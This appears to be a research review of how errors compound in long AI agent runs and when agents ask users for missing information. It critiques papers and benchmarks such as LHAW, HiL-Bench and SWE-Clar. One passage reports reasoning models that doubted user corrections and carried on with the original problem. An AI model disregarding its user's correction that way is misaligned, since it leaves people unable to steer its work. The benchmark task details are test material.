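Few agents come close to the first row. A 30% repair rate per step would fix 97% of errors within ten steps, but in *ReflectPO* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B later recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps.

The model also treats every error as repairable. Wang and colleagues add a third state, irreversible failure, which a run can enter while it contains an error. In their illustration, a run without an error has a 3% chance per step of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. About 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% at a 25% repair rate. Repair only slows the losses in this version, and even at that rate about 1% of runs would survive 1,000 steps. These rates are invented to illustrate the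 model and are not measurements of real agents.

Both calculations also assume that new errors are equally likely at every step, but one error may make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may exist because edits fail more often on hard tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inserting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy. The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

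Errors don't have to compound, however. Without repair, a million-step task has only a 37% chance of success even if the error rate is one in a million per step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a task of that length with no uncorrected errors by dividing it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as it went. Most tasks in this field can't be divided so cleanly.

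### Do agents have a half-life?

The best-known data on how success varies with task length come from the evaluation organization METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates tasks by how long they take a human and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord showed that a simple model fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing, called its hazard rate, for each minute the task would take a human. A constant hazard rate gives the agent a half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. For 99.9% reliability, the longest feasible task is about 1/700 of the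 agent's 50% horizon.

A task would have a constant hazard of failure if it consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Ord took the fit of this model to agents' results as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans' success rate fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, possibly because humans correct more of their mistakes.

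Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard rate is constant and lower if it falls. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If the hazard rate falls, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. METR's original curve fits slightly better still, and it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher than the Weibull curve does.

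The curves combine tasks of different difficulty, so they can't show that agents become safer as they get further into a task, perhaps by catching their mistakes. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and Ord had raised the same concern in a footnote in 2025.

For example, suppose that an agent fails at a constant rate of 50% per hour on hard tasks and 5% per hour on easy ones, and that half the tasks of every length are hard. It succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. Treating these figures as a single survival curve gives a hazard of 27.5% in the first hour, 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third, although the hazard never changes within a task. Zhao shows that a Weibull shape of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task.

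Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these possibilities. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, attempts at the same task will usually have the same result. Zhao used this agreement in METR's data and found signs of a *rising* hazard for all five of the strongest models in the first data release, and for three of the five models that could be tested the same way in the second.

But this reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger gap. Longer chains put more numbers in the prompt, which accounted for most of Qwen3-8B's gap and about half of the second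 model's.

The half-life is therefore still useful for estimating success at task lengths fairly close to the 50% horizon, but it can't show whether agents notice and repair their mistakes, because that requires a record of which steps went wrong.

### When errors are never repaired

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) contains such a record for 10,664 runs. Three of the four tasks were to keep account balances up to date, follow a variable through a series of assignments, and apply a series of edits to a string. In the fourth, the agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes and had to inspect each node to learn which came next. The nine models ranged from an open model with 1.2 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. The three proprietary models, including GPT-4o-mini, were small or older and far behind the best models of late 2026.

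A curve of the form *r*^*H*, where *r* is the reliability of each step and *H* is the number of steps, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recovered afterwards. Mittal concludes that errors behave as absorbing states, which a run doesn't leave once it enters them, as in the model without repair.

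The decline was steepest on the hidden chain. Seven models had a perfect score with two links, but none exceeded 33% with sixteen:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

These figures don't fit a constant reliability per step. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links, so constant reliability would give about 76% with sixteen, but the actual rate was 13%. Either later steps were harder, or something else went wrong in long runs. Mittal found that the models increasingly produced output that the software couldn't read as a valid action. The rise in the last row is also impossible under the formula, though it may be noise.

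Mittal argues that the hazard rises during a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But if errors are never repaired, accuracy falls even when the hazard is constant, because a growing share of runs already contain an error. The projections to longer tasks are also unreliable. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and a predicted success rate of 42% at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

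The finding that agents rarely recovered is more convincing, but it depends partly on the tasks. In these tasks, one wrong edit to a string spoils every later version, and nothing later draws attention to the error. Shortening the history visible to the agent made success fall faster as tasks got longer, which suggests that agents relied on their earlier work.

The model without repair therefore suits long calculations and other work in which each result feeds the next and nothing exposes an error. The model with repair suits coding with good tests, where errors cause visible failures and the agent can change its files. Once an agent can send messages or spend money, Wang and colleagues' third state is necessary, because some errors will be impossible to repair by the time anyone notices them.

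### When the correction itself comes late

A late correction can also do harm if the situation has changed in the meantime. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a group of agents that influence one another's beliefs while a verifier pushes them toward the truth, based on what they believed some rounds earlier. In the simplest case, the verifier subtracts the full error it observed two rounds earlier. An error that starts at 1 then goes to 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, and the swings keep growing because the verifier keeps correcting an error that is already gone. With this delay, the swings die out only if each correction subtracts less than about 62% of the observed error. Longer delays require smaller corrections.

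This result is for a linear model, and the experiments don't settle whether it also holds for language models. In numerical estimation tasks, five of six language models made more variable errors when the delay was longer. In a larger study with 400 factual questions, the agents declined to answer so often that Itkin could not determine whether delay made errors more or less variable.

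## Experiments that supply missing information at fixed points

If work built on a wrong assumption takes a lot of effort to redo, an answer should be worth less the later it comes, but researchers can't predict from theory how quickly its value falls. They can measure this by giving an agent the missing fact at a chosen moment and comparing its success with that in runs where the fact came earlier, later or never. The agent doesn't have to notice the gap or ask about it, but the tasks must have a known gap, and there must be some evidence that agents need the fact that would fill it.

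### Removing a fact from a complete task

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such tasks from three existing benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas, agents complete short tasks by calling tools on real servers. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company in which agents work with files, spreadsheets and office systems. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix reported problems in real code repositories.

A language model reads each complete prompt and picks out segments, short pieces of information that it could remove. It assigns each segment to one of four types:

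- **Goal:** what to produce, such as the file format or the columns of a table.
- **Constraint:** the rules for producing it, such as a date range or a spending limit.
- **Input:** where to find the data, such as a file name or a database.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as what a company means by a "qualified lead".

The model also rates each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could work out the right one. A segment's priority is its criticality times (1 − guessability). The name of a required output file is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1. The name of an equally critical input file has a priority of 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder.

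The model then rewrites the prompt to hide one or more segments. In one task, the agent has to color a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue. Deleting the color leaves an instruction to change the background color. The model can also replace the color with vague wording ("a specific shade of blue") or with a generic phrase ("an appropriate color"). On tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 30% after deletions and 19% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to guess confidently, while an omission is easier to recognize. Their published tasks use only deletion, removing one or two segments each.

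Finally, agents attempt each rewritten task several times, and the software records which of the task's checks each attempt passed. These results determine the variant's class:

| Class | Result of the trial runs |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails |
| Divergent | At least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end in different states |
| Benign | Every attempt ends in the same successful state |

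When every attempt fails in the same way, the deletion may have created a different but complete task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "Find all users". Pu and colleagues use another language model to identify these cases and discard them. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign, and they discarded the other 18. The published collection has 285 variants across the three benchmarks.

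The classes depend on which agents ran the trials. When Pu and colleagues tested five models on the outcome-critical variants from MCP-Atlas without supplying the missing fact, none had a pass@3 above 14%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 45% on the outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro, perhaps because the surrounding code sometimes contains the missing fact.

### Delivering the answer on schedule

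Gulati and colleagues used 84 of these variants, with 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. Thirty-seven were outcome-critical, 28 were divergent and 19 were benign. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 84, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted those from MCP-Atlas.

Each model made three attempts at each variant under seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition, the agent had the complete prompt from the start, and in another, it had the incomplete prompt and never received the missing fact. In the other five, it started with the incomplete prompt, and a message supplied the fact 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through.

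The percentages refer to *B*, the average length of the same model's three full-information runs, rounded to a whole number of actions. For a fraction *f* of the run, the message follows action number

max(1, ⌊*B* × *f*⌋)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. If a model with full information needs 28, 30 and 33 actions for the quarterly sales report, *B* is 30. The 50% message then comes after action 15, at the next point where a user could speak. It might read, "By the way, I should have mentioned: I'm looking at fiscal quarters." The agent continues from wherever it is, with its files and history intact. It has no tool for asking questions.

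The percentages become misleading when tasks are short:

| *B* | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 actions | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| 7 actions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On MCP-Atlas, *B* ranges from 6 to 20, so the 10% message almost always comes after the first action. In one successful run of seven actions, GPT-5.2 had only read a configuration when the message arrived.

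On SWE-Bench Pro, *B* ranges from 1 to 121. When it is 1 or 2, all five messages arrive after the first action. Gulati and colleagues kept the one-action tasks to preserve their sample size, so some early answers count as late ones in the averages. This makes the SWE-Bench Pro curves flatter than they should be.

### How much a late answer helped

The table gives pass@3 for the three types of information with the most data. A pair is one variant attempted by one model.

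| Missing | Benchmark | Pairs | Never | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Goal | SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Goal | TheAgentCompany | 65 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Input | MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
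| Input | SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Input | TheAgentCompany | 50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Constraint | MCP-Atlas | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Constraint | SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Constraint | TheAgentCompany | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of an answer fell fastest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. An answer after the first action helped nearly as much as having the goal from the start, but by 70% it didn't help at all. In one of these tasks, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet but didn't name one. The user wanted CSV, but the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. Agents that learned this at 10% produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and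 by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Success fell from 14 of 18 pairs (0.78) to 7 of 18, and with so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the first rate runs from about 0.55 to 0.91. Even this interval is too narrow, because different models attempted the same tasks, so the pairs aren't independent.

On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers kept much of their value. Answers supplied 90% of the way through a task kept about two-thirds of their value for goals, 60% for inputs and about half for constraints. This may be because code is easier to revise, and because on the shortest tasks even the 90% point comes after the first action.

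On TheAgentCompany, the curves are nearly flat. Agents that received the goal during the run did no better than those that never received it, and even agents with full information scored only 0.20. When the missing information was a constraint, no attempt succeeded under any condition. The constraint results on MCP-Atlas also don't show whether timing matters, because agents given the constraint from the start did no better than agents that never received it.

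There is very little data on missing context. MCP-Atlas has only five pairs, so one pair changes the result by 20 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 12 pairs, agents did better without the context (0.75) than with it from the start (0.67), presumably by chance.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

The results in Gulati and colleagues' paper don't support the abstract's claim that delaying any type of clarification past the middle of the run "degrades performance below never asking at all". On SWE-Bench Pro, answers at 70% and 90% gave better results than no answer for all four types of information. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about goals scored 0.39, against 0.40 with no answer, a difference of less than one pair. The largest shortfall in the table is for inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90%, where the scores were 0.25 and 0.33, a difference of about two pairs out of 28. Later in the paper,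 Gulati and colleagues write that there is no sharp cutoff after which clarification becomes useless.

A late answer can do harm in a particular run. In one task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should be in thousands. Some introduced rounding errors when they rescaled the finished figures, and scored worse than agents that never received the instruction. But the averages don't show that this is usual.

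Another headline claim is that a missing goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while a missing input keeps its value until about 50%. On MCP-Atlas, the input curve does look flatter, but mainly because there was less to lose. Full information improved pass@3 by 0.40 for goals and only 0.24 for inputs. As a share of that improvement, an answer was worth:

| Missing, on MCP-Atlas | 10% | 30% | 50% |
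| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 95% | 25% | 10% |
| Input | 54% | 12% | 12% |

By this measure, answers about inputs lost their value at least as early as answers about goals. The SWE-Bench Pro results don't show a clear difference between them either. The data support asking about goals very early in short tasks with one right approach, but they don't show that agents can wait to ask about inputs.

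Gulati and colleagues found a point of no return, at 30%, only for outcome-critical variants with a missing goal or constraint. For divergent and benign variants, and for missing inputs and context, no timing gave a statistically significant improvement over no answer.

The 30% result depends on the sample size as well as on the agents, so answers may still help after that point. Gulati and colleagues tested five timings, so they required stronger evidence for each one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal supplied at 90% raised pass@3 by 25 points, but with only 21 pairs, that gain does not meet their threshold in a simple comparison of proportions. A larger experiment could yield a later point of no return for the same agents and tasks.

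### Work done before the answer

Gulati and colleagues also measured wasted work, which they define as the share of pre-message actions whose effects don't appear in the full-information run. For SWE-Bench Pro, they report the number of such actions instead.

| Time of message | TheAgentCompany | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 0.7 actions |
| 30% | 9.6% | 39.7% | 4.3 actions |
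| 50% | 13.7% | 49.2% | 5.0 actions |
| 70% | 17.6% | 52.6% | 8.3 actions |
| 90% | 21.7% | 52.9% | 10.4 actions |

Waste builds up faster than the percentages suggest, because they are shares of a growing number of actions. For an MCP-Atlas task with a *B* of 13, the 10% message comes after one action and the 90% message after 11. The average waste would then rise from about 0.4 actions to 5.8.

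Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because an action absent from the full-information run may still have been useful. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may look through the database and learn something it needs later. Two fully informed runs of the same task can also differ, and these figures count that variation as waste. The variation may explain part of the 38.4% on MCP-Atlas, where the agent has usually taken only one action. Comparing full-information runs with one another would show how much it explains.

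The measure also leaves out the work of repairing mistakes after the answer arrives, so it is not an upper bound on the total extra work a delay causes. It does capture wasted work that pass@3 does not measure. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that learns a constraint at 70% succeeds as often as one that learns it at 30%, but waste across the benchmark is about twice as high at 70%.

### Do the models agree about timing?

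Gulati and colleagues compared how different models' success varied across variants and timings to see whether timing effects come from the task or the model. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two models rank all the cases in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. τ was between 0.78 and 0.87 for the three models on TheAgentCompany, and between 0.34 and 0.67 for the four models on all benchmarks combined. They conclude that the timing effects are mostly a property of the tasks.

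Agreement between models' rankings doesn't show that they agree about when an answer helps, because models can agree only about which tasks are hard. If one task is easy for every model at every timing and another is impossible, the models' rankings will agree even if timing has no effect. Agreement was highest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made almost no difference. The same problem affects AUROC when researchers pool it over tasks of different difficulty. A better test would compare how much each model's success on a given variant changes between an early answer and a late one.

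### Problems with the baselines

Gulati and colleagues' full-information results in this experiment are surprisingly low, ranging from 12% to 80% on MCP-Atlas and from 0% to 29% on TheAgentCompany. Pu and colleagues had chosen tasks that agents could handle with complete prompts. In their tests, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 87% to 100% on the original MCP-Atlas tasks and 54% to 69% on those from TheAgentCompany.

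The gap is especially hard to explain for missing constraints on MCP-Atlas. In Pu and colleagues' tests, the same three models passed about a third of these variants without the missing fact, whereas Gulati and colleagues' agents passed 12% with it. Differences in the choice of variants, the addition of DeepSeek V3.2 and the grading may all contribute. Pu and colleagues count an attempt as successful if it passes at least 75% of the checks, while Gulati and colleagues describe the grading as a match on tool outputs.

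Gulati and colleagues attribute the low scores on TheAgentCompany to the difficulty of the tasks, but Pu and colleagues' results suggest that the experimental setup was at least partly responsible. The flat curves on that benchmark are weak evidence about timing, because most runs would have failed regardless of what the agent knew.

On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, agents sometimes did better when the fact came late. With a missing input, pass@3 was 1.00 when the answer came 10% of the way through and 0.83 when it was in the original prompt. None of these differences is statistically significant. The experiment also mixes the effects of timing and emphasis, because a separate message draws attention to a fact that might be overlooked in a long prompt. Sending the same message before the first action would separate the two effects.

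The published table also has more pairs than should be possible on two benchmarks. With three models, the 30 variants on TheAgentCompany allow at most 90 pairs, but the table has 130. On SWE-Bench Pro it has 88, although 18 variants allow only 54. Some pairs may appear under more than one type of information, but Gulati and colleagues say they assigned each pair to only one. On MCP-Atlas, the table has only 74 of 144 possible pairs because they dropped a pair if any of the required runs did not finish properly. If runs were more likely to break off when they were long or the agent was confused, the remaining pairs would not be typical.

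### Other agents, other updates

No one seems to have directly replicated this experiment, and its models are well behind the best of late 2026. The closest comparison is a slightly earlier benchmark by Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They rewrote 165 web-browsing tasks so that the agent needed an update from the user to succeed. They recorded how the agent handled the original request, replayed that run up to a chosen point, and then sent the update. Replaying the run removes a source of noise, because the agent's actions before the update are identical in every comparison at that point.

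They sent updates at 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the recorded run. All six models succeeded more often with an update than without one at all four points, which is further evidence against the claim that late answers are worse than none. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of the tasks without an update, 47% with an update at the 20% point, and 57% with one at the 80% point. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 42% between those two points.

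Zou and colleagues conclude that large models benefit from later updates while smaller ones get worse, but the evidence about smaller models is unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 have identical results at 40, 60 and 80% on all five websites, and two other models have identical results at 80%. The Haiku rows are probably copies of the DeepSeek rows. They list Haiku's success rate at the 60% point as 28%, but it was about 38% in the main experiment when the update added a missing detail at that point.

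Late information can be hard to use even when the agent has no actions to undo. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections 10% to 90% of the way through models' reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. The models had taken no external actions, yet accuracy fell by up to 60% when corrections came late. The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that the correction was genuine and continued with the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's voice saying it had verified the correction eliminated the loss in accuracy on two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on harder problems.

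Wu and colleagues placed most of their corrections inside the model's reasoning, where they may invite more doubt than a message from the user would. Still, their results suggest that some of the decline on MCP-Atlas could come from agents ignoring the message rather than from work they couldn't redo. Varying the wording of the message would test this.

The best evidence for newer models comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 100 software projects from paid freelance jobs and simulated the clients. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the projects when it asked all its questions before writing code, 26% when it could also ask while coding, and 6% with no client. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39%, 13% and 5% under the same conditions. These results are consistent with early answers being best and late answers being better than none. However, the agents chose their own questions,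 and those that asked while coding understood the requirements less well by the end, so timing was not the only difference.

### From the value of an answer to the value of noticing

Supplying the missing fact at a fixed point measures how much an answer helps at that time, regardless of whether the agent noticed the gap, asked a sensible question or had a user who could answer it. Because the agent doesn't have to notice the gap, the experiment can't measure detection latency, but its results can be combined with data on when agents notice gaps.

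Whether it is better to notice some gaps early or all of them late depends on how quickly answers lose their value during a run. Suppose one agent working on MCP-Atlas tasks with missing goals notices the gap at 10% of the run in half of the tasks and never notices it in the others. On the published curve, its expected pass@3 is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.59. A second agent that always notices the gap, but only at 50% of the run, has an expected pass@3 of 0.44. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives 0.66 for the first agent and 0.67 for the second.

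This calculation assumes that an answer is worth the same whether or not the agent asked for it. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that agents may plan differently when they can't ask, and advise reading their curves as upper bounds on the value of the information. But a late answer might also be worth more to an agent that knows about the gap, because it can put off the steps that depend on the missing fact, while an agent that hasn't noticed the gap or can't ask about it has no reason to wait.

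An answer can also arrive later than the question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search for the missing fact, ask for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with plenty of independent work can be better off asking sooner, because the person may answer while the agent does that work. Forced injection leaves out this choice and the disruption to the user.

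## Experiments that let the agent decide when to ask

To find out when agents notice a missing fact for themselves, researchers give them a tool for asking the user questions and let them decide when to use it. A question is evidence that the agent has noticed that information is missing. Not asking is harder to interpret, because an agent may notice the problem and choose to guess.

### Three hundred sessions with a question tool

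Gulati and colleagues ran three models for 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany that were missing information. When an agent asked a question, a simulated user replied with the missing fact. The table shows times as fractions of each run's length.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with at least one question, out of 100 | 52 | 23 | 0 |
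| Questions in all sessions together | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Average time of the first question | 43% | 50% | – |
| Median time of the first question | 50% | 50% | – |

The agents' prompt warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the tool to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash did not use the tool in any of the 100 sessions.

These rates vary between experiments, even for the same model. Pu and colleagues gave the same warning to the same three models on the same benchmark, and GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The two teams used different selections of tasks and may have set up the agents differently.

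The average time of the first question leaves out the 225 sessions without one. Averaging detection delay over only the noticed mistakes has the same problem. Treating each session without a question as if the agent first asked at 100% of the run gives averages of 70% for GPT-5.2, 88.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two models that asked are then 18 points apart instead of 7. This count is somewhat harsh because agents were right not to ask in some of the sessions, which included benign variants that agents can usually complete without the missing fact.

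Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, though they add that other differences between the models could explain the result. Their own examples don't support the suggestion, because they describe GPT-5.2, the less successful model, as asking specific questions, such as whether to use fiscal or calendar data for the first quarter, and Claude as asking broad ones, such as what format the user would like. Claude also asked nothing in 77 of its 100 sessions, so its success rate reflects its questions only slightly.

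### Too late for goals, but not clearly for inputs

Gulati and colleagues conclude in their abstract that no current frontier model asks within the best window. For missing goals, this is right if the MCP-Atlas curve applies here. On that benchmark, an answer kept nearly all its value at 10% of the run and very little by 50%. Of the 75 first questions in the free-asking sessions, 54 (72%) came between a quarter and halfway through the run, so at most 21 came in the first tenth.

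For missing inputs, the paper's conclusion conflicts with its own results. Gulati and colleagues say the useful window for inputs ends at about 50%. They describe GPT-5.2's average of 43% as inside that window and Claude's 50% as reasonable.

The comparison also combines two benchmarks, since the windows come mainly from MCP-Atlas and the free-asking sessions used the longer tasks of TheAgentCompany. On TheAgentCompany, answers about inputs helped most when they came halfway through the run, and answers about goals made no reliable difference at any time. The differences for inputs were only one to three of 50 task-model pairs, so they don't show that agents should wait until halfway. But the results also give no evidence that the agents in these sessions lost anything by asking when they did.

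A better test would measure both things on the same tasks, using the same measure of time, and report the time of the first question separately for goals and inputs. The published averages combine goals and inputs, so they can't show whether a model asked about goals sooner.

### What each question was worth

Pu and colleagues compared agents' success on LHAW's incomplete tasks with and without a question tool. A language model simulated the user, with access to the complete prompt, and supplied only facts from that prompt. Asking helped most when the agent needed the missing information. On the outcome-critical variants from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's pass@3 rose from 14% to 70% with the tool.

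Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the gain in pass@3, in percentage points, by the number of questions the model asked in all its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points on the 100 MCP-Atlas variants, but Claude asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 asked about 480. Claude therefore gained about 0.17 points per question, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

The measure is unreliable when gains are small. The highest value in the study is 0.24, for Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, but it comes from a gain of 4.8 points, or about four of 85 variants. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet its average share of checks passed was 7 points higher with the question tool available than without it. The other three models' average shares rose by between 4.9 and 8.1 points, so their gains may owe little to the answers they received.

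Gain per question also does not account for when the agent asks. A question asked before the first action counts the same as one asked just before submission, unless the delay makes the agent fail.

Pu and colleagues' data do show how well agents distinguish gaps that matter from gaps that don't. In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants and 58% of runs on benign ones. When instructed to plan before acting, it asked more often on the benign variants (88%) than on the outcome-critical ones (77%). The test had only 15 benign variants, but a model that asks this often when it could finish the task without asking is reacting to something other than need, perhaps the warning in the prompt.

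A sentence in the prompt about the user can substantially change how many questions an agent asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas when its prompt described a user waiting in a live session to answer. It asked 124 when the prompt described a busy executive to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. Compared with runs without questions, the average share of checks passed rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the executive. Evaluations of when agents ask should therefore report what the agents were told about the person answering.

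### Looking for badly timed questions

Pu and colleagues also had a language model read the runs that contained questions and flag faults in them. Two of the flags concern how early or late the questions came:

- **Late clarification:** the agent asked after the point where the answer would have been useful. The flag applies only if the task needs the information early.
- **Upfront question dump:** the agent asked at least three questions, all in the first 10% of the run, without exploring in between.

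The published results combine these with a flag for questions in an illogical order. The combined category covers 0% to 4% of runs with questions, depending on the model, and 0% to 6% of those that also failed. On these figures, bad timing is the rarest fault, although Gulati and colleagues cite the analysis as independent evidence that agents ask at the wrong time.

The low rates don't show that agents ask on time either. The analysis excludes runs without a question, and starting critical work before asking, labeled "premature execution", falls under a different category, under-clarification. That category covers 21% to 31% of runs with questions and 36% to 54% of the failed ones. It also includes asking too few questions and proceeding on assumptions, so the share due to acting too soon is unknown.

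The flag for upfront questions could rarely apply, because no model averaged more than two questions in the runs where it asked any. Pu and colleagues did this analysis on MCP-Atlas, whose short tasks also left little room for a question to be late.

Asking everything at the start may not be a fault. In *SWE-Clar*, agents that asked the client all their questions before coding completed far more projects than agents that could also ask while coding. A user may also prefer one interruption to four. Asking early is wasteful mainly when the agent could have found the answers itself, or doesn't yet know enough to ask the right questions.

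### Gaps that appear only during the work

HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, is built around gaps of this last kind. It has 300 tasks, half of them coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and half from BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn a question in English into a database query. Human annotators planted 1,131 blockers in them, between three and five per task. A blocker is a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that the agent can resolve only by asking:

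| Type | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | 42% | The user wants a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The user asks about "the early days of the platform", which could mean almost any period |
| Contradiction | 22% | The user asks for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric |

The agent asks through a tool that takes one question at a time. A language model compares the question with the task's list of blockers. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers several blockers resolves at most one, and a very broad question resolves none.

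Many blockers become visible only as the agent explores. In one database, for example, seven columns have similar labels about ratings, and nothing indicates which one holds the overall rating. An agent that has read only the request has no reason to ask which column to use.

When Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 without access to the databases, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Missing information and ambiguous requests accounted for most of the drop. The share fell least for contradictions, because the request often contains both conflicting statements.

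This result comes from one model and one kind of task, and it doesn't prove that the other blockers were invisible at the start. "Quick pit stops" is undefined in the request, so the agent could have asked immediately, though it could also reasonably have checked the database for a definition first. The rating columns are a clearer case of a blocker that was invisible at the start, because the question doesn't arise until the agent has seen them.

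Advice to ask within the first 10% of a run therefore can't apply to every gap. It works for a missing file format, which the agent can notice from the request. For a gap that appears at step 12, the fair measure is how long after step 12 the agent asks.

### How much agents lose when they have to ask

Trinh and colleagues compared each model's pass@3 when it had all the answers from the start with its pass@3 when it had to ask for them:

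| Tasks | Model | All answers given | Has to ask | Blockers resolved | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
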